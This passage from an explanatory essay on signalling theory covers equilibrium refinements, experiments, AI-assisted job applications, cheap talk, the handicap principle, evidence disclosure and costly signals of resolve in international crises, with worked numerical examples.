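Under a stricter rule, known as D1, the receiver considers which type would be more eager to send the unexpected signal. If every response that would leave one type no worse off would make another type better off, the receiver should rule out the first. Suppose a worker has 0.75 units. The weakest workers would need a wage of at least 2.25 to make this worthwhile, as would the best, who already keep 2. A middling worker would gain at any wage above 1.875. The employer should therefore conclude that she is middling and pay her 2, which leaves her with 1.625 instead of 1.5, so the partial pool fails.

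According to Wolitzky, D1 selects the least-cost separating outcome in Spence's model for any number of types. Cho and Sobel (1990) extended the result to a wider class of games in which all types prefer the same responses and the single-crossing condition holds. D1 does not answer the objection about rare bad types, because with two types it rules out the same pools as the intuitive criterion.

### What people and learning procedures do

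Laboratory experiments let researchers set the payoffs and see which equilibrium people reach. In *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, Brandts and Holt (1993) used two kinds of game, each with two Nash equilibria. In the first, only one equilibrium relied on threats that the receiver would never carry out. In the second, neither did, but only one satisfied equilibrium dominance, which says that nobody sends a signal that could only make them worse off and is the idea behind the intuitive criterion. Brandts and Holt varied the payoffs without changing which equilibria existed. This changed how play adjusted, and under some payoffs the participants reached the less refined equilibrium more often.

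One explanation is participants' early experience. If the first few people to order beer are wimps, receivers may learn to challenge beer drinkers, and surly players may switch to quiche before anyone discovers the mistake. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* reports that Brandts and Holt predicted that the way people form beliefs could lead to less refined equilibria, and confirmed this in experiments. Their account correctly predicted which way players would switch but not how quickly.

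*Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* reports another experiment relevant to the case in which nearly everyone is able. Firms knew more than investors about their own value and could burn money to signal it. Equilibrium dominance often predicted badly when another equilibrium was better for everyone. The outcome seemed to depend on how much a valuable firm could earn by breaking away and signalling its type. In Spence's example, an able applicant who breaks away from the pool can gain at most 0.25 if half of the applicants are less able, but at most 0.05 if one in ten is. The incentive to break away is therefore weakest when nearly everyone is able, which is also when the criterion's prediction is least plausible.

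Xiaoxue Sherry Gao, in an experimental study whose title also begins *Job Market Signaling*, tested the criterion in a market where a degree costs both types the same but the less able are more likely to drop out. Because there is only one level of degree, the criterion can eliminate the pool in some cases and not in others. Suppose the degree costs 0.6, the able always pass and the less able pass half the time, with outputs of 2 and 1 as before. If four applicants in five are less able, everyone earns 1.2 in a pool without degrees. An able applicant would keep 1.4 with a degree, while a less able one could expect at most 1 from enrolling, so the criterion eliminates the pool. If only half are less able, everyone in the pool earns 1.5, and nobody gains by enrolling. Separation is an equilibrium in both cases.

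Gao found that the types separated less completely when the criterion could not eliminate the pool, so the criterion had some predictive value. They also separated less completely when workers were more averse to risk. Gao reviewed earlier experiments, including the 1992 and 1993 studies by Brandts and Holt, and concluded that behaviour broadly follows equilibrium predictions but never completely. Whether participants reach the more refined equilibrium depends on how complex the game is and how the researchers designed it.

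Theories of learning support the intuitive criterion more than these experiments do. Wolitzky describes a model by Daniel Clark and Drew Fudenberg in which large populations of long-lived senders and receivers learn by playing. Senders try out unusual signals, so receivers learn which types send them. The resulting rule is stricter than the criterion in every signalling game. Laboratory participants may have too little time or reason to experiment this much.

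Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, ran four learning algorithms on small signalling games. The algorithms reliably reached separating equilibria in which every player had a single best choice, and they also reached a pooling equilibrium of this kind when it was the only equilibrium. When a game had several pooling equilibria, the outcome for three of the algorithms depended on where they started. Only one algorithm ever reached a semi-separating equilibrium, and it did so only sometimes. Sahitaj and colleagues proved that learning converges near separating equilibria in which every player has a single best choice, but their results for pooling are only experimental.

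### When imitation becomes cheap

A signal can lose its value if a new technology lets weaker senders produce it almost as easily as stronger ones. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, cites two 2025 studies, by Galdin and Silbert and by Cui and colleagues, which found that written job applications had become less informative. Cui and colleagues also found that employers relied more on work histories. A 2026 study by Abbas Nejad and colleagues, which Vaccari cites, found that weaker applicants' cover letters improved the most. But Wiles and colleagues found that help from an older kind of writing software increased hiring, with no sign that employers were less satisfied.

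A signal can still work when it becomes less costly to send. Suppose a writing tool reduces the cost of a unit of quality in a cover letter from 1 to 0.1 for less able applicants and from 0.5 to 0.05 for able ones. Able applicants can separate themselves by writing letters of 10 units instead of 1, at the same total cost of 0.5. If the tool reduces their cost per unit only to 0.09, separation still takes 10 units but costs them 0.9. If letters can't reach 10 units, or if the cost per unit becomes the same for both types, able applicants can't separate themselves.

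In Vaccari's model, able and less able applicants can keep sending letters of the same quality even though better letters always cost the able less. Applicants can write by hand or pay a membership fee for an AI tool, and the employer can't see which they chose. The tool saves the less able more effort, so they switch to it at a lower letter quality than the able do.

In this example, a unit of quality written by hand takes 1 unit of effort from a less able applicant and 0.5 from an able one, as before. The tool has a membership fee of 0.36 and no charge for use. It can produce up to 2 units of quality, each of which takes 0.1 units of editing effort from a less able applicant and 0.05 from an able one. Less able applicants start to use the tool at a quality of 0.4, and able applicants at 0.8.

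| Quality of the letter | Cost to a less able applicant | Cost to an able applicant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 2.2 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

Suppose four applicants in five are able, and everyone submits a letter of quality 0.4 and receives a wage of 1.8. Improving the letter to 0.7 would cost an able applicant another 0.15 but a less able one only 0.03. Under D1, the employer should attribute the better letter to a less able applicant, who would write it for a smaller raise. To stand out, an able applicant would have to go beyond 2.2 units, which would cost her at least 0.36 more than her current letter. Being recognised as able would raise her wage by only 0.2, so she stays in the pool.

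The able could also separate in this example, but only by writing letters of 2.44 units at a cost of 0.68, compared with 1 unit at a cost of 0.5 without the tool. Vaccari likewise finds that AI assistance can leave society worse off even when letters still fully reveal ability, because the extra signalling can cost more than the tool saves. Pooling can be better for society if it saves enough effort to make up for less accurate judgements.

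Pricing matters as much as the tool's quality. If there is no membership fee and users pay what each use costs to provide, able senders keep a cost advantage that grows with every improvement to the tool, so D1 eliminates pooling. Vaccari finds that competition between providers of the same existing tool leads to these prices. But if each provider must first pay to develop the tool, there may be only one provider, which can then choose prices that sustain pooling.

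Employers can also ask for something that AI can't easily do for the applicant, such as a supervised work trial. Vaccari assumes that able applicants have a larger cost advantage in a trial than in writing. Able and less able applicants can then send the same signal only if they all do as much of the trial as the employer allows. Otherwise, an able applicant could stand out by doing a little more. A long enough trial separates the types whatever the tool costs. A moderately longer one may leave the employer knowing less than before, because the AI provider can respond by changing its prices and selling to less able applicants instead of able ones.

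## Whether a believable signal has to be costly

People often summarise signalling theory by saying that only costly signals are believable. Spence's job-market model fits this summary, because the employer ignores applicants' claims about themselves, so able applicants need a costly education to show their ability. The general argument has three premises: the sender and the receiver want different things, the sender could send the same message if it were false, and the receiver can't check it. The conclusion is that an honest sender has to use a costly signal to be believed.

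Each premise is false in many ordinary situations, and messages that cost nothing can then be informative. Even when all the premises are true, the conclusion is too strong, because a signal stays honest through what it would cost a liar to send it, and an honest sender may bear no cost.

### When interests conflict only in part

Cheap talk means messages that cost nothing to send, whether true or false, and that the receiver can't check. Sobel explains that it fails in the job market because all applicants want the highest wage, so they would all make whichever statement led to it. Cheap talk can be informative only if different types of sender want different responses.

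Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) modelled how much a sender can convey when her interests differ somewhat from the receiver's. Suppose an agency knows how much money a public project needs, which is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100 million. A ministry decides how much to spend. It wants to match the need, while the agency wants it to spend 10 million more than the need. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between actual spending and the amount it wants.

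The agency can't credibly report an exact figure. If the ministry believed every report, an agency whose project needed 50 million would report 60 million. If the ministry then subtracted 10 million from every report, the agency would add 10 million more.

A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the agency says only "small" or "large", and the ministry takes "small" to mean a need below 30 million. The ministry then spends 15 million on a small project and 65 million on a large one, the average need in each range. An agency whose project needs 25 million would like 35. Saying "large" would bring 30 million too much and saying "small" 20 million too little, so it truthfully says "small". An agency whose project needs 35 million would like 45, and by the same reasoning it truthfully says "large".

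The dividing line is the need at which the agency is indifferent between the two words. Measure needs on a scale from 0 to 1, and let b be the agency's bias, the extra amount it always wants. At the dividing line x, the agency's preferred spending must lie halfway between the ministry's two responses:

x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which means x = ½ − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the line is at 0.3, as in the example. With a bias of 0.25, it falls to zero, so no project counts as small. The agency can convey nothing at that bias or above. A third message becomes possible only if the bias is below 1/12. With a bias of 0.05, the agency can distinguish needs below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, and above 0.47. Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium in their model, the sender reveals only the interval that contains the truth.

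With a bias of 0.1, the two-word report reduces the ministry's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031. The agency's average loss falls by the same amount, because it also suffers when spending bears no relation to need. The agency would gain further if it could commit to reporting exact figures, but without that commitment the ministry has no reason to trust them.

Common interests do not guarantee communication either. If the ministry ignores what the agency says, the agency has no reason to choose its words carefully, and the ministry is then right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and Sobel notes that one exists in every cheap-talk game, even if both sides want exactly the same thing. The intuitive criterion can't rule it out, because when messages are free the agency can choose among all of them at random, so that no message is unexpected.

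Sobel also describes settings in which a biased sender can reveal more. An agency that always wants more money for each of two projects may be unable to say credibly how much either needs, but it may still be able to say credibly which needs more, because a false ranking would direct money to the wrong project. A ministry with two informed advisers can compare their reports and respond to any disagreement in a way neither adviser likes. This can make both honest if their biases are small compared with the ministry's range of responses.

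Biologists have found a similar role for shared interests. In John Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game, a mother decides whether to feed her chick or keep the food, and only the chick knows how hungry it is. The two share genes, so the chick also benefits when its mother survives. Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann studied a version in which begging costs nothing. Sobel reports that hungry chicks may then beg and well-fed ones stay quiet, if mother and chick are closely enough related and the chick is already fairly well fed.

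### When some senders won't lie

The second premise, that the sender could send the same message if it were false, does not account for people who dislike lying. Sobel cites experiments by Uri Gneezy and by Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik in which some participants were reluctant to lie even when lying would have earned them money.

Cheap talk in the job market can be informative if some applicants tell the truth even when lying would earn them more. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants are able and produce 2 each, that the other 50 produce 1 each, and that half of the less able always tell the truth. If the employer asks applicants about their ability, 75 claim to be able, and 50 of those claims are true. The employer pays 1.67, the average output of this group, to those who make the claim and 1 to those who don't. The honest less able applicants therefore earn 0.67 less than they would by lying,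 and the able earn less than they produce because some of the others lie.

A sender may also be honest so that the receiver will believe her next time. *Cheap talk when interests conflict*, a study of animal communication, presents a model in which low-cost signals can evolve despite a conflict of interest if the same individuals meet repeatedly. Lying can then cost the sender later, even though the message itself is free.

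### The handicap dispute

The claim that honest signals must be costly has been most influential in biology. Zahavi noticed that many animals have displays that seem to harm them. A peacock's tail may make it harder to escape predators, and a chick's loud begging may attract them. He argued that a healthy male can survive with such a display more easily than a sickly one, so females can use it to choose a mate. Biologists call this the handicap principle. Animals don't need to plan their signals for it to work, because natural selection favours those whose displays lead to more surviving offspring.

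Many biologists doubted the handicap principle until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which males differ in quality and a stronger display costs a better male less. According to Vetmeduni, the veterinary university in Vienna, the model persuaded even Zahavi's former critics, and textbooks began presenting the principle as a general explanation of honest signals. Grafen wrote that if a trait signals quality, "it must be a handicap".

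Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that this doesn't follow. In both Grafen's model and Charles Godfray's 1991 model of begging chicks, they constructed equilibria in which the signals are honest and cost nothing, even though the animals' interests conflict.

Suppose, for example, that a dark patch of feathers attracts mates, a benefit worth 1 to any male. Growing the patch is free, but rivals attack males who have one, and these attacks hurt weak males more than strong ones.

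| Cost of the patch to a strong male | Cost of the patch to a weak male | Strong male's net gain | Weak male's net gain | Who has the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Only strong males |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | Only strong males |
| −0.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.5 | Only strong males |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | All males |

In the first three rows, the patch is equally reliable whether it costs a strong male something, costs him nothing or benefits him directly, perhaps because rivals learn to avoid him. In the last row, the patch costs a strong male as much as in the first, but weak males also gain by having it, so females learn nothing from it. They would eventually stop responding to it, and the gain of 1 would disappear. The patch is reliable only if it costs a weak male more than 1.

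Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, extended this result to signals that can vary continuously. Suppose a chick calls for r units of food and its parent provides them. Each unit is worth 1 to the chick, but the parent does best to give it n units, an amount that depends on how hungry it is. The call may also affect the chick directly, for instance by using energy. Honesty requires that the chick do best by asking for exactly n. One direct effect that achieves this is D − (r − n) − (r − n)², where D is the effect of an honest call. The chick's total payoff is then

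r + D − (r − n) − (r − n)² = n + D − (r − n)².

This is highest when r equals n, whatever the value of D. A chick that should get 4 units and asks for 5 gains 1 unit of food but loses 2 through the direct effect, so it is 1 worse off than if it had been honest. This holds whether the honest call is costly (D below zero), free (D equal to zero) or beneficial (D above zero). Számadó and colleagues derive a general formula of this kind, which requires only that a small exaggeration bring no net gain and that larger ones bring a loss.

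They argue that Grafen's conclusion depends on two further assumptions. The first is that a stronger signal always costs a given animal more than a weaker one, and the second is that the lowest-quality animals send no signal and bear no cost. Together these assumptions guarantee that every other honest animal bears some cost.

A defender of the handicap principle can reply that the assumptions are usually true. Large antlers take more energy to grow than small ones, and an animal without antlers spends no energy on them. The free call in the chick example also requires an odd pattern of costs. With D at zero, a chick that should get 4 units can call for 4 at no cost, but a call for only 2 would cost it 2. It is hard to see why a quieter call would cost more. If staying silent is free and louder calls always cost more, an honest call can't be free. Számadó and colleagues accept that the assumptions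 may be realistic in some cases but object to treating the result as a general law.

Számadó and colleagues quote another defence, that costly signalling theory gives the "ultimate, adaptive rationale" for honesty, while physical limits on what an animal can fake are one mechanism that produces it. They agree about the mechanism but reject the larger claim. Part of this disagreement is about terminology, since economists use "costly signalling" for any model in which signals have a cost, while biologists usually mean the handicap principle. If "cost" includes what a cheat would incur, the two sides are much closer. Sobel reads Zahavi's own argument as already relying on the single-crossing condition, because Zahavi assumed that displays were less costly for healthier males.

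Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, nevertheless call the principle erroneous and try to explain how it became so widely accepted. According to Vetmeduni's summary, they blame misreadings of Grafen's models, but consider the models themselves sound as accounts of how animals divide their resources between survival and reproduction. The mathematical criticism is convincing, because a single honest signal that costs nothing refutes the claim that all honest signals must be costly, and the critics have found many. But the mathematics can't establish how many signals in nature cost nothing.

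Some field evidence supports this. Számadó and colleagues cite studies in which begging calls cost chicks far less than biologists had often assumed. In other studies, the peacock's train did not hinder movement, and males with longer trains took off faster than those with shorter ones. The take-off result is hard to interpret because males with longer trains may also be stronger, and might take off even faster without their trains. Lachmann and colleagues had already argued that measuring honest animals' costs is the wrong test, and that researchers would learn more by exaggerating a weak animal's signal and recording what happens to that animal.

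Experiments and simulations can vary the cost of cheating directly. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) tested the two explanations on human participants and concluded that condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling. *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* describes a simulation of microbes that use chemical signals to coordinate. Cooperating microbes produced a basic signal at no cost, while liars incurred a cost to produce the same signal. Liars appeared only when the costs of signalling and responding were both very low, and even then they were extremely rare. Both studies support the idea that costs to cheats can keep signals honest, but neither can show how common this is among wild animals.

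### A guarantee that costs an honest seller nothing

A seller can create a cost that only a dishonest seller would pay. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) gives the example of a shopkeeper who knows whether a product is defective but profits from selling it either way. His advice to buy is cheap talk, so a customer may turn down even a sound product.

Suppose the product sells for 60 and is worth 100 to the customer if it is sound and nothing if it is defective. Half of these products are sound, so a customer who ignores the shopkeeper's advice expects the product to be worth 50 and doesn't buy. Now the shopkeeper promises to refund the full price of a defective product and to pay 5 to have it collected. Selling a defective product would leave him 5 worse off, so he recommends only sound ones. The customer can trust his recommendation, and the shopkeeper never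 has to pay a refund.

Unlike this guarantee, the warranty on a used car costs even the owner of a sound car something, because she expects to pay for some repairs. In Geffner's model, the shopkeeper also makes his promise before he knows whether the product is sound, so making it reveals nothing about quality. The promise works by changing what he gains from giving false advice.

The customer can't check the advice when she hears it, but someone must be able to establish later whether the product was defective, and the shopkeeper must have no way to avoid paying. Geffner shows that even then, if both sides choose their promises at the same time, they can end up with a lower combined payoff than in any equilibrium without promises, because each chooses the promises that serve its own interests.

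### Evidence that the receiver can check

The third premise fails when the sender has verifiable evidence, which she can withhold but not fake. Sobel's example is a pianist who can show how well she plays if there is a piano in the room. She could play badly on purpose, but she can't play better than her ability allows. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most theories of direct communication assume either cheap talk or such evidence.

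In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that people with verifiable evidence may reveal all of it voluntarily. Suppose a sender holds a card with a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. She can show the card or hide it, but she can't lie about the number. The receiver tries to guess the number, and the sender wants his guess to be as high as possible.

If nobody showed a card, the receiver would guess 3, the average. Senders with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show their cards. A hidden card would then be a 1, 2 or 3, so the receiver would guess 2, and senders with a 3 would show theirs. That would lower the guess to 1.5, so senders with a 2 would show theirs too. Only senders with a 1 would have no reason to show their cards, so the receiver would know that any hidden card is a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

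In the job market, a free and reliable test of ability would have the same effect. Able applicants would take it and earn 2, and the employer would conclude that anyone who refused was less able. In the least-cost separating outcome, able applicants keep only 1.5 because they pay for education. The test would give the employer the same information without that expense, even though interests conflict as much as before.

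Unravelling requires the receiver to know that the sender has evidence. Suppose half of the senders have no card to show, although each still has a number, and the receiver can't tell who they are. Senders with a card now show a 3, 4 or 5 and hide a 1 or 2. When the receiver sees no card, his best guess is about 2.6, because most of the senders who show nothing don't have a card. A sender with a 2 would therefore do worse by showing it. If only one sender in ten lacked a card, the guess would fall to about 1.7, and only senders with a 1 would hide their cards.

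Disclosure may also be incomplete if senders want the receiver to believe different things. The argument assumes that every sender wants him to guess high. If some wanted to look strong and others weak, he wouldn't know what to infer from a hidden card.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this kind of game in the laboratory. Senders disclosed favourable numbers but often withheld less favourable ones. When a sender withheld her number, many receivers were not sceptical enough and guessed too high. The senders' decisions fitted what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average, so senders were right to think that hiding a low number could benefit them.

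Receivers made these mistakes mainly when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. A customer who buys something once may therefore be easier to mislead by omission than a professional buyer who sees hundreds of disclosures and learns how they turn out. The experiment shows that people may fail to draw the correct inference even in a simple game where they know the other player has the information, whereas the theory assumes that every receiver draws it.

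### When the ability to disclose does harm

Unravelling can work as the theory predicts and still leave the sender worse off. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) give an example with an attacker and a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker doesn't know the defender's type and chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. Both players' payoffs depend on the defender's type and the attacker's choice.

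| Attacker's choice | Payoff to a strong defender | Payoff to a weak defender | Attacker's payoff if she is strong | Attacker's payoff if she is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0 | −10 | −2 | 3 |
| Minor attack | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| No attack | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Without further information, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from no attack, so he launches a minor attack. The defender then gets 2 whether she is strong or weak.

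Now suppose an AI system whose goal is to help the defender learns her type and can publicly prove it. If she is strong, the system discloses this, the attacker stays away, and she gets 3. The attacker knows that the system would have disclosed her strength, so when it discloses nothing, he concludes that she is weak and launches a major attack, and she gets −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

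The defender would be better off if the system never disclosed anything, but it can't credibly commit to that, because disclosure would raise her payoff from 2 to 3 whenever she turned out to be strong. Mattsson and colleagues point out that she could keep her payoff of 2 if the system were able to commit in advance. The same problem would arise without AI if the defender knew her own type and could prove her strength.

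The harm depends on how sure the attacker is that the system knows the defender's type. Suppose the payoffs are the same, but the system learns her type only half the time and the attacker can't tell when. If he hears nothing, he puts the chance that she is weak at two in three. A minor attack is still his best choice, because a major one gives him a higher average payoff only if that chance is above three in four. The defender's average payoff is then 2.25, slightly more than without the system. Disclosure harms her once the system learns her type more than two thirds of the time.

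### What a believable signal requires

When interests conflict and the receiver can't check a signal, he has reason to believe it only if sending it falsely would not benefit the sender. The agency's statement that its project is small can pass this test even though the agency spends nothing to make it, because calling the project large would bring it far more money than it wants. An expensive course fails the test if less able applicants would also gain by taking it. To judge a signal, the receiver therefore needs to know what a dishonest sender would gain and lose by sending it, which he can't learn from the amount an honest sender paid.

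## Threats and promises: paying in advance and raising the cost of backing down

When a government warns that it will fight for an island, its rival faces the same problem as Spence's employer. A government that would give up the island has just as much reason to issue the warning, so the warning alone is cheap talk. To be believed, a government can do something that shows it already wants to fight, or change its situation so that it will want to fight if the rival attacks.

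Schelling called a change of this kind a commitment. A general who burns the bridge behind his army stops his soldiers from retreating, but doesn't show the enemy how brave they are. A signal, by contrast, reveals what the sender wants and need not restrict what the sender does next. The political scientist Dan Reiter lists several commitments that Schelling and others described, including binding alliance treaties, small forces stationed abroad, and computers with the power to start a war.

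Martin (2010) writes in *International Institutions* that scholars of international relations often confused commitment with signalling until James Fearon separated them. The two are easy to mix up because one act can do both. Suppose a president vows on television to defend the island and would lose votes by giving it up. Presidents who know they would never fight may avoid the vow, so making it is some evidence that he would fight. The vow can also commit him, because a president who was wavering may now fight to save his career.

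### Paying in advance

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) modelled two kinds of costly signal. A state bears the cost of a sunk-cost signal when it sends it, whatever happens later, and the signal doesn't change how attractive fighting is relative to giving way. Fearon's example is mobilising troops, although he acknowledged that pure cases are rare.

Suppose an island is worth 10 to a resolved state and 4 to an unresolved one, and the rival can't tell which it faces. The state keeps the island if it convinces the rival of its resolve, and otherwise gets nothing. If convincing the rival takes a payment of 6, a resolved state gains 4 and an unresolved one would lose 2. With any payment between 4 and 10, only a resolved state gains by paying, so the rival can tell which type it faces by whether the state pays.

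Both states would pay the same amount, but they differ in what they stand to gain. This satisfies the single-crossing condition, as did the difference in costs between Spence's applicants.

The benefit of keeping a rival away depends on what each state would do if the rival attacked. Suppose an island is worth 10 to a resolved state and 4 to an unresolved one. The unresolved state would give up the island if attacked, so keeping the rival away is worth 4 to it. The resolved state would fight and expects to end up 2 better off than if it gave up the island, so keeping the rival away is worth only 8 to it. A payment would then have to be between 4 and 8 to show resolve. Now suppose both states value the island at 10, and the unresolved one would give it up only because it fears war more. Keeping the rival away is then worth 10 to the unresolved state and still 8 to the resolved one, so the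 unresolved state would be willing to make any payment that the resolved state would.

### Raising the cost of backing down

Fearon's other signal is tying hands, which increases the penalty for backing down if a challenge comes and otherwise carries no penalty. The penalty is usually audience costs, the harm a leader suffers at home for making a threat and not carrying it out.

Suppose half of all rivals would attack even a resolved state, while the other half attack only if they expect no resistance. An unresolved state considers making a public threat that it doesn't mean. If the rival stays away, the state keeps an island worth 4. If the rival attacks, the state gives up the island and its leader pays a penalty of 6. The expected value of the bluff is

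½ × 4 + ½ × (−6) = −1.

Saying nothing and giving up the island would leave the state with 0, so it doesn't bluff. A resolved state can make the same threat without incurring the penalty, because it fights if the rival attacks. Promises can tie hands too, as the shopkeeper's offer of a refund did.

In this example, any penalty above 4 stops the bluff. A sunk payment of 2 would be enough, because a state without resolve would pay at most 2 for an even chance of keeping an island worth 4. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) derives the general result that a penalty has to be larger than a payment to separate the two types, because a bluffer loses the payment every time but suffers the penalty only when a rival attacks.

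The threat commits the unresolved state to fighting only if war would be less bad for it than the penalty of 6 for backing down. If fighting would leave it 8 worse off than giving up the island, it would back down and take the penalty. If fighting would leave it only 2 worse off, it would fight once it had made the threat. The expected value of making the threat would then be ½ × 4 + ½ × (−2) = 1, so the state would make it.

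### Why leaders prefer the riskier method

Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this is more likely to lead to war than paying in advance. To see why, suppose in the island example that resolved and unresolved states are equally common, and that going to war rather than giving up the island leaves a resolved state 2 better off and an unresolved state 2 worse off.

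| | Paying 2 in advance | Making a threat with a penalty of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| What a resolved state can expect | 4 | 6 |
| What an unresolved state can expect | 0 | 1 |
| Average across both | 2 | 3.5 |
| Chance of war | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |

When states signal by paying in advance, an unresolved state doesn't pay and gives up the island, so only resolved states fight. With a threat, resolved states avoid the payment, and unresolved states keep the island if the prospect of resistance deters the rival. Rivals that aren't deterred attack, and unresolved states now fight them too. Sawada and colleagues point out that a defender may not take all the costs of war into account, so the method it prefers may be worse overall.

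The extra risk disappears if war would leave the unresolved state 8 worse off, because that state then makes no threat. The chance of war is then one in four under either method.

Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff. If rivals believed a small signal, leaders unwilling to fight would send it too, and rivals would stop believing it. Leaders willing to fight would therefore send a larger one, up to the point where bluffing was no longer worthwhile. A leader who sent a smaller signal would show only that he was unwilling to send the larger one. Fearon found it puzzling that leaders in some real crises still seem to bluff.

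Real signals may combine paying in advance with tying one's hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observes that a state pays for mobilisation whatever happens, but mobilisation also ties its hands by improving its chance of winning a war. States can bluff in his model.

Another explanation is that leaders may be unable to create a large enough penalty. Suppose the largest available penalty is 2, and war would leave an unresolved state 8 worse off. A bluff that rivals believed would be worth ½ × 4 + ½ × (−2) = 1, so unresolved states start to bluff. Rivals then have less reason to believe threats, and more rivals attack. If unresolved states are common enough, this continues until a threat keeps away only one rival in three, when a bluff is worth ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × (−2) = 0. A resolved state that makes a threat is now attacked two-thirds of the time instead of half,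 and it fights each time. Sawada and colleagues find that such small penalties always lead to more war than sunk-cost signals do, even though the unresolved states never fight.

### Two more kinds of cost

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) argues that Fearon's list is incomplete. The sender incurs a sunk cost when signalling, regardless of what they do later, while tying hands brings a penalty later, and only if the sender backs down. Other combinations of timing and condition are possible.

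| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does following through change the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At the time of the signal | No | Building a nuclear base in an allied country |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Guarding and maintaining the base |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it backs down | A public threat that would cost a leader votes |
| Reducible cost | At the time of the signal | Yes, fighting offsets some or all of it | Building bomb shelters |

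Instalments can add up to more than the initial cost. Quek puts the cost of the special facilities for storing American nuclear weapons at existing European airbases at $384 million in total, and estimates that maintaining a single base costs about $260 million a year. But a government may stop paying, so a rival may discount the later instalments unless something else forces the government to pay them.

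A reducible cost lowers a state's losses from fighting without necessarily improving its chance of victory. Suppose a state spends 3 on shelters that would reduce its losses in a war by 3. A resolved state in the island example can then expect ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 − 3 = 4.5. If it had spent the same amount on something useless in war, it could expect only 3. An unresolved state with shelters would gain 1 by fighting instead of losing 2, so shelters would give it the resolve to fight. It doesn't build them, however, because its expected value would be ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 − 3 = −0.5. In this case, building shelters therefore reveals that a state was already resolved.

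Quek uses these mechanisms to explain a puzzle that Jervis raised about President Kennedy. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kennedy took steps that were cheap and did little to improve America's military position, which should have made them easy to dismiss as bluffs. These included a civil defence programme and plans for fallout shelters, both of which would have reduced the losses in a war. In the Cuban missile crisis a year later, he announced a naval blockade, whose costs and risks would continue as long as it lasted, and evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo.

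Soviet military intelligence also reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. The report reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, just before he decided to write a letter proposing a peaceful settlement. He learned from the same batch of intelligence that American forces had moved to a very high state of alert and that an American journalist had told Soviet agents an intervention in Cuba was close. The hospital order is a good example of a reducible cost, but nobody can tell how much it contributed to his decision.

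### The dispute over audience costs

Tying leaders' hands works only if backing down hurts them. Tomz (2007) tested this in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* with experiments inside public opinion surveys. An experiment can compare a leader who makes a threat and backs down with one who stays out from the start, with the threat as the only difference. Tomz found audience costs across a wide range of conditions, and they grew as the leader escalated the crisis.

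These experiments didn't show whether the costs were large enough to matter. Trager and Vavreck (2011) point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare these costs with the political cost of going to war. In the island example, a survey might detect a penalty of 2, but unresolved states would still bluff. If war would leave a state 8 worse off, only a penalty above 8 would make it fight.

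In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Snyder and Borghard report that audience costs rarely played a significant role in the post-1945 crises they studied, including Suez, the Iran hostage crisis, the Sino-Indian War and the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders mostly avoided threats that would commit them, because they wanted to learn how far the other side would go before deciding what to do. President Eisenhower's administration, for example, said it would respond to aggression at places and with means of its own choosing, which left almost any response open.

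A leader who has made a vague threat can get out of it by claiming that the rival's action wasn't the kind he had warned against, or that a boycott of the Olympics counted as the punishment. Snyder and Borghard also argue that voters care more about the results of a policy than about whether a leader keeps his word. They found no case in which a public that opposed military action punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In a few crises audience costs played a secondary part, but the public had wanted a hard line before the leader said anything, so it is hard to separate anger at the broken threat from anger at the policy.

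The authoritarian governments that received these threats also didn't understand audience costs in the way the theory assumes. A leader may still fight to avoid a penalty for backing down, but the penalty can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it.

If audience costs are high, leaders won't make threats they don't mean, so historians will rarely see a leader punished for backing down. In the first version of the island example, the penalty of 6 deters every bluff, so no leader incurs it. Counting punished leaders is therefore a poor test of Fearon's theory. But Snyder and Borghard also examined how leaders weighed their choices, and the leaders' preference for vague threats is harder to reconcile with the model, which implies that they should want to tie their hands. Reiter likewise argues that states in practice avoid tying their hands.

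Sawada and colleagues cite many studies that find evidence of audience costs, but they think there is less evidence that these costs are usually large enough to commit a leader to fight. That seems a fair reading of the research on both questions. A public threat may make a leader somewhat more credible, but a rival would be unwise to assume that the leader can no longer back down.

### Whether receivers draw the right conclusion

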